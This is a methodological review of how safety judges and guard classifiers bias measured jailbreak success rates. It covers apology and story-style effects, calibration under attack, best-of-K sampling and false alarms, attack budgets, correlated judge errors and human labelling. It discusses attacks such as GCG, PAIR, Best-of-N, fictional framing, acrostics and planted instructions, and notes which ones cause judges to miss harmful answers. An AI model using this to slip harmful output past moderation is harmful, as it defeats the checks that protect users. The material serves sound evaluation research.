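Chat models often apologize when they refuse, so an answer that contains an apology is more likely to be harmless. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, point out that this can make a judge look better than it is. If 80 per cent of the harmless answers in a test set contain an apology, a judge could match most of the human labels just by detecting apologies.

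Eleven language models from 2023 and 2024 served as judges. They chose the safer of two answers or declared a tie, rather than labelling each answer harmful or harmless. In one test, each judge compared an answer with a copy that differed only in opening with an apology, so the right verdict was a tie. The score was the percentage of comparisons in which the judge preferred the apologetic copy minus the percentage in which it preferred the original. Nine judges favoured the apologetic copy, with scores ranging from 39 to 97 points, the highest being GPT-4 Turbo's. Command R Plus was nearly neutral at −2, while Command R favoured the original, at −49.

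These scores exaggerate the practical effect, because when two texts are otherwise identical, even a very slight preference for an apology can decide every comparison. In a more realistic test, the judges compared answers from two different models, with the apology added to all of one model's answers. This changed that model's win rate by between −8 and +15 points. The apology also included a statement that the chatbot could not respond, so, like Zhou and colleagues' opening refusal, it added a claim as well as a polite tone.

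How often a judge agreed with people did not predict how much the apology affected its verdicts. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human majority 67 per cent of the time and Command R Plus 62 per cent. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose a panel of three judges partly because their biases offset each other. The panel reduced the apology's effect but did not remove it.

The study also found that length alone had little effect on these judges, at least in side-by-side comparisons. Rewording an answer to make it longer, without adding information, changed a model's win rate by no more than 2 points. But Eiras and colleagues found that adding new, harmless text could make some judges miss most or all of the harm.

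### Is a guard model's confidence accurate under attack?

Many guard models give a probability along with each verdict. An operator may use the probability to set a cutoff or to send doubtful cases to a human reviewer. A guard model is well calibrated if, say, 90 per cent of the verdicts it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models of that time. They sorted each model's verdicts into 15 bands by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

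ECE = Σ<sub>m</sub> (n<sub>m</sub> / N) × |accuracy<sub>m</sub> − confidence<sub>m</sub>|,

where n<sub>m</sub> is the number of verdicts in band m and N the total. If a model gives 100 verdicts with 95 per cent confidence and 70 are right, its error is 25 points.

The six models that can screen requests had calibration errors of 34.9 to 69.3 points on requests altered by attacks. On the answers to such requests, all nine models had calibration errors of 12.1 to 30.8 points. WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8 on the altered requests but a calibration error of 34.9 points, so a model can classify well even when its confidence poorly matches its accuracy.

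Poor calibration under attack doesn't show that the attack caused it. WildGuard's calibration error was 6.3 points on a set of plain harmful requests and 34.9 on the altered ones, while Llama Guard 3's rose from 8.8 to 46.2. These are large increases, but the two sets were not built from the same requests. Two versions of Aegis-Guard had smaller errors on the altered requests than on the plain ones.

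The comparison is closer for answers, because two of the datasets contain largely the same answers, paired with the plain request in one and the altered request in the other. The average calibration error over the nine models was 19.8 points with the plain requests and 20.3 with the altered ones, so the attacks made almost no difference on average. Some individual models changed more, in both directions. The error of HarmBench's classifier rose from 15.1 to 27.1 points, and that of Llama Guard 3 fell from 27.2 to 20.8.

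The request shown with an answer can also affect the verdict. Liu and colleagues replaced the answers with a blank space, which contains nothing harmful. On average, Llama Guard 3 gave the blank a 63 per cent probability of being safe after harmless requests and 16 per cent after harmful ones. A judge that relies on the request could therefore score the same answer differently depending on how well an attack disguises the request. Testers can remove the effect of the disguise by always showing the judge the original request.

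Better calibration would not by itself make a comparison of attacks neutral. Temperature scaling, one way to improve calibration, divides a model's raw scores by a constant, which makes its probabilities more or less extreme. It lowered the average calibration error on answers to attacks from 20.3 to 17.1 points. But it never changes which of the two labels gets the higher probability, so the verdicts and measured attack success rates stay the same at a 50 per cent cutoff.

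### From a style effect to an attack-type effect

A judge's sensitivity to style biases a comparison only if the attacks produce that style at different rates. Let w be the share of an attack's harmful answers that are stories. The judge's true positive rate for that attack is then

TPR = w × TPR<sub>story</sub> + (1 − w) × TPR<sub>plain</sub>,

and the false positive rate follows in the same way from the harmless answers.

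Suppose a fictional-framing attack produces a story 80 per cent of the time and a translation attack does so 10 per cent of the time, whether or not the answer is harmful. Suppose also that each attack truly succeeds half the time. The error rates that Eiras and colleagues measured on original answers and on stories then give the following expected results.

| Judge | Fictional framing | Translation |
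|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 42% | 53% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57% | 54% |

Although the two attacks are equally effective, translation scores 11 points higher than the fictional framing with HarmBench's classifier and 3 points lower with Llama Guard 3. The error rates come from only 50 answers of each kind, so the example shows how classifier errors can distort a ranking but does not estimate the bias in any published one.

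How much style affects a verdict can also depend on the topic of the answer and which model wrote it. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the opening refusal reversed 46 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on disinformation but none of its 17 correct verdicts on malware and hacking. It reversed 39 per cent of correct verdicts on answers written by Vicuna and 8 per cent on those written by GPT-4. An attack that often makes a model refuse and then comply would therefore lose credit for a larger share of its successes if they were mainly on disinformation than if they were mainly on malware.

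Published comparisons of attacks may contain such effects. They may help explain why the trained classifier in Nguyen and colleagues' study found no successes for the fictional scenario. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) puts harmful requests into unfamiliar rhetorical forms and finds that some forms lead to far more answers labelled unsafe than others. If the chat models answer in the same forms, part of that difference could come from the judge. But a model may answer a poem in plain prose, so to check this, testers would have to count how often each form carries over into the answers.

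## Does the number of attempts favour some attack types?

Testers make more attempts per goal with some attack types than with others. Random character edits take almost no effort to produce, so a tester can try thousands of them, while a study may include only one fictional scenario or four translations. If a single harmful answer counts as achieving a goal, every extra attempt adds another chance for the attack to succeed and for the judge to make a mistake.

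### One answer or the best of many

The attack success rate estimates how often a single attempt works if each goal gets one answer, and how often at least one of K attempts works if the best of K answers is scored. The second estimate matters if attackers are persistent.

Suppose each attempt at a goal has the same probability p of success, whatever happened in the other attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all K fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>, so

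P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>.

If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 60 per cent with 90 attempts and 98 per cent with 392.

Some testers use other rules. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal only if all K attempts succeed, which has probability p<sup>K</sup>. An attack that works 90 per cent of the time passes this test on only 35 per cent of goals when K is 10. Chouldechova and colleagues also point out that "Top-1" has two meanings. It can mean the best alteration for each goal, or the single alteration that did best across all goals.

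### How false alarms accumulate

The formula also applies to the judge's mistakes. If every answer is harmless and the judge wrongly flags each with probability f, the chance of at least one false alarm in K independent answers is 1 − (1 − f)<sup>K</sup>. If f is 1 per cent, 100 answers give a chance of about 63 per cent. With the 10,000 attempts per request that Best-of-N could make in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an f of only 0.01 per cent would also give about 63 per cent.

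A judge can therefore distort a comparison even if its error rates are the same for every attack. If its false positive rate is always 1 per cent, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on 1 per cent of goals with one attempt per goal, and on 63 per cent with 100 attempts per goal.

A judge's misses matter less as the number of attempts increases. If its misses are independent, a judge that catches half of all harmful answers will flag at least one of five harmful answers 97 per cent of the time.

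A tester could require two flagged answers before counting an attack as successful on a goal. In the example with 100 harmless answers, this would lower the chance of a false success from 63 to 26 per cent, but it would also exclude goals on which the attack truly succeeded only once. *A Coin Flip for Safety* advises collecting several flagged answers per goal. This makes it more likely that at least one is harmful, but part of the increase comes from giving the attack more attempts.

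### When attempts are not independent

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed on every request, but some requests are much harder than others. Suppose an attack succeeds on 1 per cent of attempts. If every request has the same chance, 100 attempts at each will succeed on 63 per cent of requests. But if a tenth of the requests have a 10 per cent chance and the rest have none, 100 attempts at each will succeed on only about 10 per cent. For a given average, unequal chances always produce a lower best-of-K rate than the formula predicts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore models each request's chance as a draw from a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1.

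Several answers to the same altered text are also less useful than one answer to each of several altered texts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) counts alterations per request and answers per alteration separately. Suppose half of all alterations give a 20 per cent chance of success per answer and half give none. Ten alterations with one answer each will succeed at least once 65 per cent of the time, but one alteration with ten answers only 45 per cent of the time.

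Attacks such as PAIR break the assumption in another way, because each rewording depends on the previous attempts. The chance of success may rise as the search improves on earlier rewordings, or the search may stop finding better ones.

Judge errors also tend to cluster. A judge that wrongly labels one rambling answer as harmful will probably mislabel similar answers to the same request. If the average false positive rate is still 1 per cent, clustering concentrates the false positives on fewer goals, so the share of goals with at least one false positive is below 63 per cent.

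### One answer against 392

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89 per cent of goals against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31 per cent for GCG, the attack that adds an optimized string. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, GCG searched for 500 steps and then got one answer per goal. Generation Exploitation left the request unaltered but collected 392 answers per goal, eight under each of 49 settings for how the model chooses its words. A scoring model then picked the answer that looked most harmful, and the judge assessed only that answer.

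The 58-point gap does not show which method is more effective, because GCG's rate is based on a single answer, while the other method's is based on the best of 392. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that it would be fairer to count a GCG success if any of 392 strings from its search worked.

They also repeated the experiment with 49 answers per request under each setting. On the 13B model, a single answer succeeded about 20 per cent of the time under almost every setting. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is. A higher temperature made success less likely on many requests, while giving a small chance to others that had almost never succeeded. A request with a 5 per cent chance of success per answer has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success in 49 independent answers.

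### Resampling unaltered requests

Repeating a request can raise the success rate by itself, so an attack should have to do better than plain repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 50 answers to each of 160 unaltered requests from Llama 2 7B Chat, at a high temperature, and measured a success rate of 0.83. The 2024 study that supplied the requests had reported 0.31 with one answer per request. The best of that study's 17 attacks reached 0.88 with about 50 attempts per goal.

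The comparison with 0.88 is loose because the two studies used different judges. The 0.83 may also include many false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless answers, it would flag at least one of 50 independent answers on 64 per cent of requests, even if every answer were harmless. The experiment is a good reason to include a resampling baseline, but it is weaker evidence that the model gave harmful help on 83 per cent of requests.

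Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test, sending 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B at the default temperature of a common program for running models. With one answer per request, none of their three scoring methods found a success. With 100 answers per request, the search for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, the trained classifier counted 40, and Qwen3 with the StrongREJECT instructions counted 25. One of the researchers read the answers informally and found about 21 successes. If that reading is right, repetition produced real successes, but at least 19 of the classifier's 40 were false.

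### A lead that became a deficit

Nguyen and colleagues also changed the number of attempts for two attacks on Vicuna-7B, scored by Qwen3.

| Attack | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by the target model | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds) | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) |
| Fictional scenario | 32% (one answer) | 66% (five answers) |

Rewriting went from a 32-point lead to a 50-point deficit in the revised test, which allowed both attacks at most five answers per goal. The reversal does not isolate the effect of that limit, because the revised test cut rewriting's starting points from five to one as well as its possible answers from 25 to five. Each round builds on the last, so a search that starts badly may never recover, and a new starting point may help more than extra rounds.

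If each search succeeded 16 per cent of the time, at least one of five independent searches would succeed 58 per cent of the time, close to the original 64 per cent. The extra searches could explain most of rewriting's original score, but this calculation assumes that every request is equally difficult. Comparing one search of five rounds with five searches of one round would isolate the effect of search structure, since both produce five answers.

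For the fictional scenario, only the number of answers changed. The formula predicts a rise from 32 to 85 per cent, but the observed rise was only to 66 per cent. Unequal difficulty would produce such a shortfall, but so could chance, because the researchers ran the test only once, on just 50 requests.

### Who selects the answer?

When the final judge checks all K answers, a false alarm on any of them counts as a success. When a separate scorer chooses the answer, the judge checks only that one. If the scorer's errors are unrelated to the judge's, the chance of a false success in the example with 100 harmless answers falls from 63 to 1 per cent. If both models make the same mistakes, the scorer will tend to choose an answer that the judge wrongly flags as harmful, and the chance stays close to 63 per cent. A separate scorer can also choose a harmless answer over a harmful one.

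Chouldechova and colleagues found that the measured rate fell only modestly when the separate scorer selected answers instead of the judge. Most of the successes may therefore have been real. But Huang and colleagues had trained the scorer in the same way as the judge, on different examples from the same source, so the two may have made many of the same errors.

The judge has even more influence when its verdicts guide the attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* calls this "explicit judge hacking", and uses "implicit judge hacking" for attacks that pick up false positives merely by producing many answers. Even stopping at the first flagged answer has an effect, because if that flag is false, the attack never produces later answers that might have been harmful. Rescoring the saved answers with a better judge cannot recover the missing ones.

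### Equal answers, equal queries or equal computing cost

Giving each attack the same number of judged answers is the most direct way to equalize the chances of a false alarm. It also makes the baseline simple: if an attack gets five answers per request, Nguyen and colleagues recommend that testers also put the unaltered request to the model five times. However, counting only answers ignores the search an attack runs before it produces one. Their version of GCG ran 250 steps of search, with 512 candidate strings per step, to produce one answer.

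*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues for giving each attack the same number of queries, counting every answer the target model generates, including refusals and exploratory attempts. Every attack that lacks access to a model's internals has to query it, and anyone can count the queries. Companies also limit queries and may suspend accounts that send many harmful requests, so real attackers can make only a limited number.

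Even when attacks get the same number of queries, their ranking depends on how many the tester allows. He and colleagues compared Best-of-N with TAP on 200 requests to Llama 3.1 8B. TAP uses a second model to explore a branching set of rewordings. It succeeded on 60.5 per cent of requests after five queries, against 43.5 per cent for Best-of-N, but after 100 queries Best-of-N led by 96.0 to 91.5 per cent. Chance could explain this later lead, but TAP's early advantage had clearly disappeared. On GPT-4o, TAP was still well ahead after 100 queries, by 85.0 to 54.5 per cent. He and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the success rate at every number of queries up to the limit.

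Attacks with the same query limit can also use different numbers of queries. One code-based attack had eight fixed templates, so it stopped after eight attempts, yet its success rate averaged 90.7 per cent across five models. This figure may be too high, because the judge was Llama Guard 4 and *Depth, Not Breadth* found that guard classifiers inflate the success of code attacks.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, prefer to compare attacks using equal amounts of computation, by analogy with the effort needed to break a cipher. They estimate that running a model once takes 2 × N × L operations, where N is the number of parameters and L is the length of the text in tokens (words or parts of words). They add up the operations used by the target model, any attacking model, the search and the judge. The table gives their results for two open models, with computation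 in trillions of operations per request.

| Model and measure | GCG | PAIR | Random choice among eight templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (DPO version): success within 10 queries | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3 8B (DPO version): cost to reach 50% success | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: success within 10 queries | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B: cost to reach 50% success | 400 | 39 | 23 |

PAIR succeeds most often within ten queries on both models, but the templates reach 50 per cent success at the lowest cost.

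Including the judge's computation makes these differences look smaller than they are. With the typical text lengths that Ehghaghi and colleagues give, one template attempt on an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 4 trillion operations for the answer and 32 trillion for the judge. A real attacker may not need an automated judge. The published totals are also lower than the formula gives for these lengths, so the ratios between attacks are probably more reliable than the totals themselves. For closed models, outsiders can only estimate the number of operations.

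*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) instead keeps each attack's original budget and reports the average number of tokens used alongside the success rate. It argues that a common limit may stop a method from working as intended, as may have happened when rewriting was cut from five searches to one. The success rates therefore describe each method as designed, but they don't show which would do better with equal resources.

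The best basis for comparing attacks depends on the attacker. Counting queries suits someone attacking a monitored online service, and measuring computation suits someone running an open model on their own machines. But giving each attack the same amount of computation can make false positives more uneven across attacks. On the base version of Tulu 3 8B, GCG needed 6.4 times as much computation as the templates to reach 50 per cent success. Suppose the same amount of computation produced 10 judged answers from GCG and 60 from the templates, and neither attack ever worked. A judge with a 1 per cent false positive rate and independent errors would still record success on 10 per cent of goals for GCG and 45 per cent for the templates.

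## What can consistent downstream behaviour establish?

Testers need reference labels to measure a judge's error rates for each attack, and many have few or none. They can still observe downstream behaviour, meaning whatever follows from the scores, such as which texts a platform blocks. They may find equal flag rates across attacks, an unchanged ranking of classifiers, agreement among judges, or similar performance after retraining. These results support narrower claims than that the evaluation is neutral across attack types, because they can also arise from shared errors, from errors that cancel, or from a measure too coarse to show a difference.

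### Equal flag rates across attacks

Suppose a judge flags 40 per cent of the answers to each of two attacks, with one attempt per goal, even though one attack is much more effective than the other.

| | Translation | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| False positive rate | 0 | 0.3 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 0 of 50 | 24 of 80 |
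| Measured success rate | 40% | 40% |

Translation attacks succeed two and a half times as often as rewriting attacks, but false positives on rewriting make the number of flagged answers the same for both. A platform that blocked every flagged answer would block 40 for each attack. It would let through ten harmful answers to translation attacks and four to rewriting attacks, and 24 of the answers it blocked for rewriting would be harmless.

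A neutral judge need not produce equal flag rates either, since one attack may simply work better. Equal flag rates become informative only when the tester knows something about the errors. If the judge's TPR and FPR are the same on both attacks, and TPR exceeds FPR, equal expected flag rates do imply equal true success rates. Suppose instead that the tester knows only that TPR is at least 0.8 and FPR at most 0.3 on each attack. Solving the formula for the measured rate gives

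α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

so the true rate behind a measured 40 per cent could be anywhere from 14 to 50 per cent.

Rates can also match when an attack affects classifiers differently, because a verdict records only the final choice. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Jev, a commercial classifier that returns probabilities instead of text, with five chat models used as judges and two purpose-built classifiers. In one task, Jev and the chat models had to choose between the user's task and an action that an attacker had planted in the material. None chose the attacker's action more than 1 per cent of the time, so their choices make them look equally safe. But the planted instructions raised Jev's average probability for that action by 6.4 percentage points, and no chat model's by more than 1.5.

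It is unclear how much this difference matters. Jev may be easier to sway, or its probabilities may move more when they are close to zero. The chat models also had to write their probabilities into their answers, which is a less direct measure of confidence than Jev's output.

### The same ranking of classifiers

In this invented example, three classifiers each miss the same number of misspelled texts as paraphrased ones, but a fault in the test adds 15 percentage points to every measured miss rate on paraphrases.

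| Classifier | True miss rate on both attacks | Measured on misspellings | Measured on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 35% |
| C | 30% | 30% | 45% |

A ranks first and C last on both attacks. This ranking is correct, but anyone comparing the columns would conclude that paraphrasing is the more effective attack. Adding the same amount to every figure in a column doesn't change their order, so no one can detect the fault from the ranking.

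Paraphrases that are no longer harmful but are still labelled harmful produce nearly this pattern. If 18 per cent of the paraphrases have become harmless, and each classifier passes 95 per cent of harmless texts, the measured miss rates would be about 25, 34 and 42 per cent.

A ranking can stay the same even when the errors differ between classifiers. Suppose the true miss rates are 10 per cent for A and 20 per cent for B. If the fault added 15 points to A's rate and 6 to B's, A would still rank first, with 25 per cent against 26. The further apart the true rates are, the less we can infer about the errors from an unchanged ranking.

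A ranking can support a choice between classifiers within one attack type. Someone who mainly faces paraphrases could reasonably pick A, provided that any scoring error is similar for all the classifiers or small compared with the gaps between their scores. The stable order of the six judges in Mu's comparison likewise helps in choosing a judge, but it does not show that the judge treats attacks alike.

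That use fails if the judge favours some of the systems it scores. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one language model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for marking other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because the judge accepted wrong answers that it had also given. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers were marked wrong when the judge had answered incorrectly. The inflation was often larger for models from the judge's developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. If such a preference carried over to safety judging and applied equally to every attack, it could produce a ranking of systems that was stable across attacks but wrong.

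A ranking may also fail to carry over to another task. Li and colleagues tested the systems on recognizing harmful requests and phishing emails, adding false information to the input in both tasks. With the additions, Jev still blocked all the requests it had blocked before, but it no longer flagged 19 to 29 per cent of the emails it had flagged as phishing.

These figures are less exact than they look. Jev had flagged 79 harmful requests, and zero successes in 79 cases is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4 per cent, although the published confidence interval runs from 0 to 0. The 29 per cent comes from a combination of additions that the researchers tried only on phishing. They had only 62 flagged phishing emails to test, and two additions that they tried on both tasks bypassed 19 and 24 per cent of those flags. The difference between the tasks is still too large to explain by chance.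 Jev was among the hardest systems to fool in moderation, but on phishing the combination bypassed it far more often than it bypassed three of the chat models (8 to 11 per cent).

The study also found two effects that would nearly cancel in an average. One added statement made Llama Guard 3 miss 62 per cent of the phishing emails it had previously flagged. With the same statement added, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 100 per cent of inputs with planted instructions, up from 66 per cent. Per 100 harmful items, Llama Guard 3 made about 32 fewer detections and Prompt Guard 2 made 34 more, so the average detection rate across the two classifiers would hardly change.

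The classifiers were doing different tasks, so the opposite effects don't show that they would react differently to the same texts. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained to detect planted instructions treats a sentence about the input as a sign of an attack. If so, Prompt Guard 2 may have been reacting to the added sentence, and the extra flags are not evidence that it got better at telling harmful inputs from harmless ones.

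### Agreement among judges

Judges can agree often merely because harm is rare. If two judges each flag 5 per cent of answers at random, they will agree on 90.5 per cent of them, nearly always that an answer is harmless. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore recommends measures that correct for chance. One common measure is Cohen's kappa,

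κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If the two judges agreed on 93 per cent of answers, κ would be only about 0.26. But κ measures agreement and not accuracy, so it also rises when judges make the same mistakes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a score called Judge Concordance to measure agreement across a whole panel. For each answer, let p be the share of judges that call it harmful. The score is

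S = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −[p log<sub>2</sub> p + (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)].

H is the entropy of the vote, a measure of how divided it is. With four judges, a unanimous vote scores 1, a three-to-one vote scores 0.19 and an even split scores 0. A unanimous "harmful" and a unanimous "harmless" get the same score, whether or not the judges are correct.

For each of their 100 harmful requests, the researchers averaged the score over the answers and compared that average with the judges' accuracy. On several requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels. The judges' average scores did not clearly correlate with human ratings either.

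A further test measured each judge's accuracy on answers that the other three had all misjudged. One judge's accuracy fell from 0.59 overall to 0.30 on these answers, and another's fell from 0.54 to 0.17. When exactly one of the other three was right, the remaining judge's accuracy was between 0.34 and 0.45. If the judges' errors were independent, these figures would have stayed close to each judge's overall accuracy.

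The paper attributes the drop to answers that are hard for every judge, but a shared tendency to flag too much could produce much the same result. Suppose four judges each flag 80 per cent of harmful answers and 70 per cent of harmless ones, and their errors are otherwise independent. On a balanced set, their accuracy is 0.55. When three of them are wrong, the answer is nearly always harmless, and the fourth judge is right only about 31 per cent of the time. When exactly one of the three is right, the fourth is right 39 per cent of the time. These invented error rates give results close to the published figures without assuming that particular answers are difficult.

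Under either explanation, a unanimous vote is untrustworthy. A shared lean also makes voting worse than using a single judge, because a majority of three such judges flags 78 per cent of harmless answers, compared with 70 per cent for one judge. The numbers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* come only from answers that another judge had already flagged, so they probably overstate how often these judges err together across all the answers an attack produces.

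### How many independent opinions does a panel contain?

People use panels in the hope that different models make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers. The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, Kohli took the majority label of 100 people as the correct answer and recorded which judges were wrong. The number of effective votes is

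n<sub>eff</sub> = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Independent errors give φ = 0 and n<sub>eff</sub> = k, while identical errors give φ = 1 and n<sub>eff</sub> = 1. Kohli measured φ at 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1 / 0.391, or 2.6.

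The nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1 per cent of them. If their errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have been wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time. The panel's majority was right on 72.0 per cent of all pairs, almost the same as the best single judge, at 71.8 per cent. On two similar datasets the panel did worse than its best member, though a tester who lacked the correct answers wouldn't know which member that was.

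People disagree about many of the sentence pairs, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.0 votes on a task with fixed correct answers, choosing the better of two responses, even though it was right 92.7 per cent of the time. Neither task tested attacks, so the figure of two votes should not be applied to a panel of safety judges.

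Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The three most strongly correlated pairs were all of models from different companies.

Several other studies have also found that models tend to make similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for whether the models shared a developer. *Great Models Think Alike* also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If that trend holds for safety judging, replacing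 weak judges with strong ones would reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to detect by comparing judges.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. The majority of the 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

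*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This is weaker evidence of shared misconceptions, because even good forecasters err in the same direction when something unlikely happens, and the human range comes from a different study.

Models from different developers can share training data, design choices and ways of testing, as *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) points out. A type of text that was rare in all the models' training data could therefore mislead every judge on a panel.

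The closest evidence on attacks against chat models comes from Yang, Huang and colleagues' *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026). They gave four chat models 538 plain Chinese queries and 8,877 altered by 21 methods, then tested seven safety judges on the answers. Two of the methods used acrostics, which change where in a text the meaningful characters appear, and both lowered the true positive rate of all seven judges. A tester who looked only at whether the judges agreed could see them all pass harmful answers and wrongly conclude that the acrostics had failed.

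The reference labels came mainly from several language models, and three experts checked samples blind. Mistakes shared by those models and the judges could therefore go undetected. The labels also follow a policy under which faithfully copying or encoding harmful material is itself unsafe. Another policy might treat such a copy as harmless, so some apparent misses may reflect a different definition of "unsafe".

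### Similar performance after retraining

A tester might use a judge's verdicts on two attacks as training labels, retrain a classifier on each set, and find that both versions perform equally well. This shows that both sets of labels are good enough to learn from, but not that they are equally accurate, because training can average out many random mistakes.

Suppose a careful annotator would call a certain kind of text harmful with probability p, and each training label is then reversed with probability η. The text ends up with a harmful label with probability

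η + (1 − 2η) × p.

Randomly reversing fewer than half of the labels does not change which label is more likely for a given input. If an input has a 90 per cent chance of being labelled "harmful" and 30 per cent of labels are then reversed, the chance is still 66 per cent. Given enough examples, a classifier can learn the same boundary from these labels as from clean ones. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, corrupted training labels and found that a small moderation classifier kept a strong F1 score even when a large fraction were wrong. Classifiers trained on data from two attacks could thus be equally good even if the judge's random error rates on those attacks were very different.

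Na's main comparison shows that similar average scores can hide a large difference between two models. A small classifier that gives a verdict directly had an average F1 score of 82.9, and a larger model that writes out its reasoning first had 82.1. But when Na allowed only a very low false positive rate, the small classifier caught far more of the harmful texts. Na also suggests that current benchmarks may not be hard enough to show a benefit from reasoning.

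Systematic mistakes are more dangerous than random ones because a classifier can learn them. Suppose a judge labels every harmful story harmless. A classifier retrained on these labels may learn to pass all harmful stories. If the tester then scores that classifier with the same judge, the results won't show the mistake, because both label those stories harmless.

Correct test labels would reveal the problem, but perhaps only as a small drop in the scores. If the classifier has a TPR of 0.90 on the other harmful texts, its overall TPR falls to 0.81. If its precision starts at 0.9, its F1 score on that task falls by about 5 points. In an average over three tasks, like Na's, the fall would be less than 2 points, even though the classifier misses every harmful story. A test set without stories would show no change.

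### When consistency counts for more

Consistency is good evidence of repeatability. Li and colleagues sent each system the same unaltered inputs again and measured how often its decisions changed. Jev changed 1.0 per cent of its moderation decisions and none of its phishing decisions. The chat models changed between 1.5 and 8.6 per cent, depending on the model and the task. If an attack appears to change 5 per cent of decisions, that is little evidence of a real effect on a system that changes 8 per cent without any attack, but much stronger evidence on Jev.

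Consistent results on repeated inputs rule out random variation but not bias. Llama Guard 3 never changed its phishing decision when an email was repeated, yet it missed 62 per cent of its earlier detections after a single statement was added. Repeatability also depends on which output the tester compares. Jev's numerical severity rating changed on 75 per cent of repeated moderation inputs, but these changes rarely crossed a cutoff, so its final decisions were stable.

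Agreement between judges is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose 10 per cent of answers are harmful, and each of two judges has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1. An answer that one judge flags has a 50 per cent chance of being harmful. If both judges flag it and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 90 per cent. If the second judge always repeats the first one's verdict, the chance stays at 50 per cent.

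Judges with unrelated weaknesses can still be misled by the same faulty test. In Li and colleagues' first test of requests translated into Chinese, 23 to 38 per cent got past the five chat models but only 8 per cent got past Jev. The chat models came from two developers, and the results for all five suggested that Jev was much more robust. But the translation model had refused to translate 43 per cent of the requests, so the chat models had probably passed many inputs that no longer contained anything harmful. Once the researchers had a translation of every request, the rates for all six systems were between 8 and 14 per cent, too close to tell the systems apart.

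Checking several judges is still useful because disagreement can expose a fragile result. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) scored nearly 276,000 items with three language models, which all agreed on only 22.4 per cent. For some of the chat models it tested, scoring the same answers with one judge instead of the majority changed a safety method's measured effect from helpful to harmful or vice versa. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found that its judges' verdicts were only moderately correlated, so it reports results under several of them. If an attack leads under every judge, its lead at least does not depend on which of those judges the tester chose.

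Comparing attacks requires the judges' errors to be independent on each attack's texts, not just on average. Two judges might make unrelated mistakes on ordinary prose but the same mistakes on acrostics, in which case their agreement would be informative only on the prose. Their verdicts alone can't distinguish these cases, because the verdicts match if both judges are right and also if both make the same mistake.

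## How can human labels detect and correct unequal errors?

To measure a judge's error rates on each attack, testers need people to label a sample of the answers. The labellers have to apply the same policy to every attack, and the sample has to include flagged and unflagged answers from each attack. Testers can then see whether the error rates differ between attacks and, within limits, correct the attacks' success rates for those errors.

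### A policy for the answers that attacks produce

The labelling policy has to cover the kinds of answer that some attacks produce more often than others, such as stories, half-answers, encoded text and repetitions of the request. If it doesn't mention stories, labellers will make up their own rules for them, and the resulting inconsistent labels will mostly affect attacks that use fictional framing.

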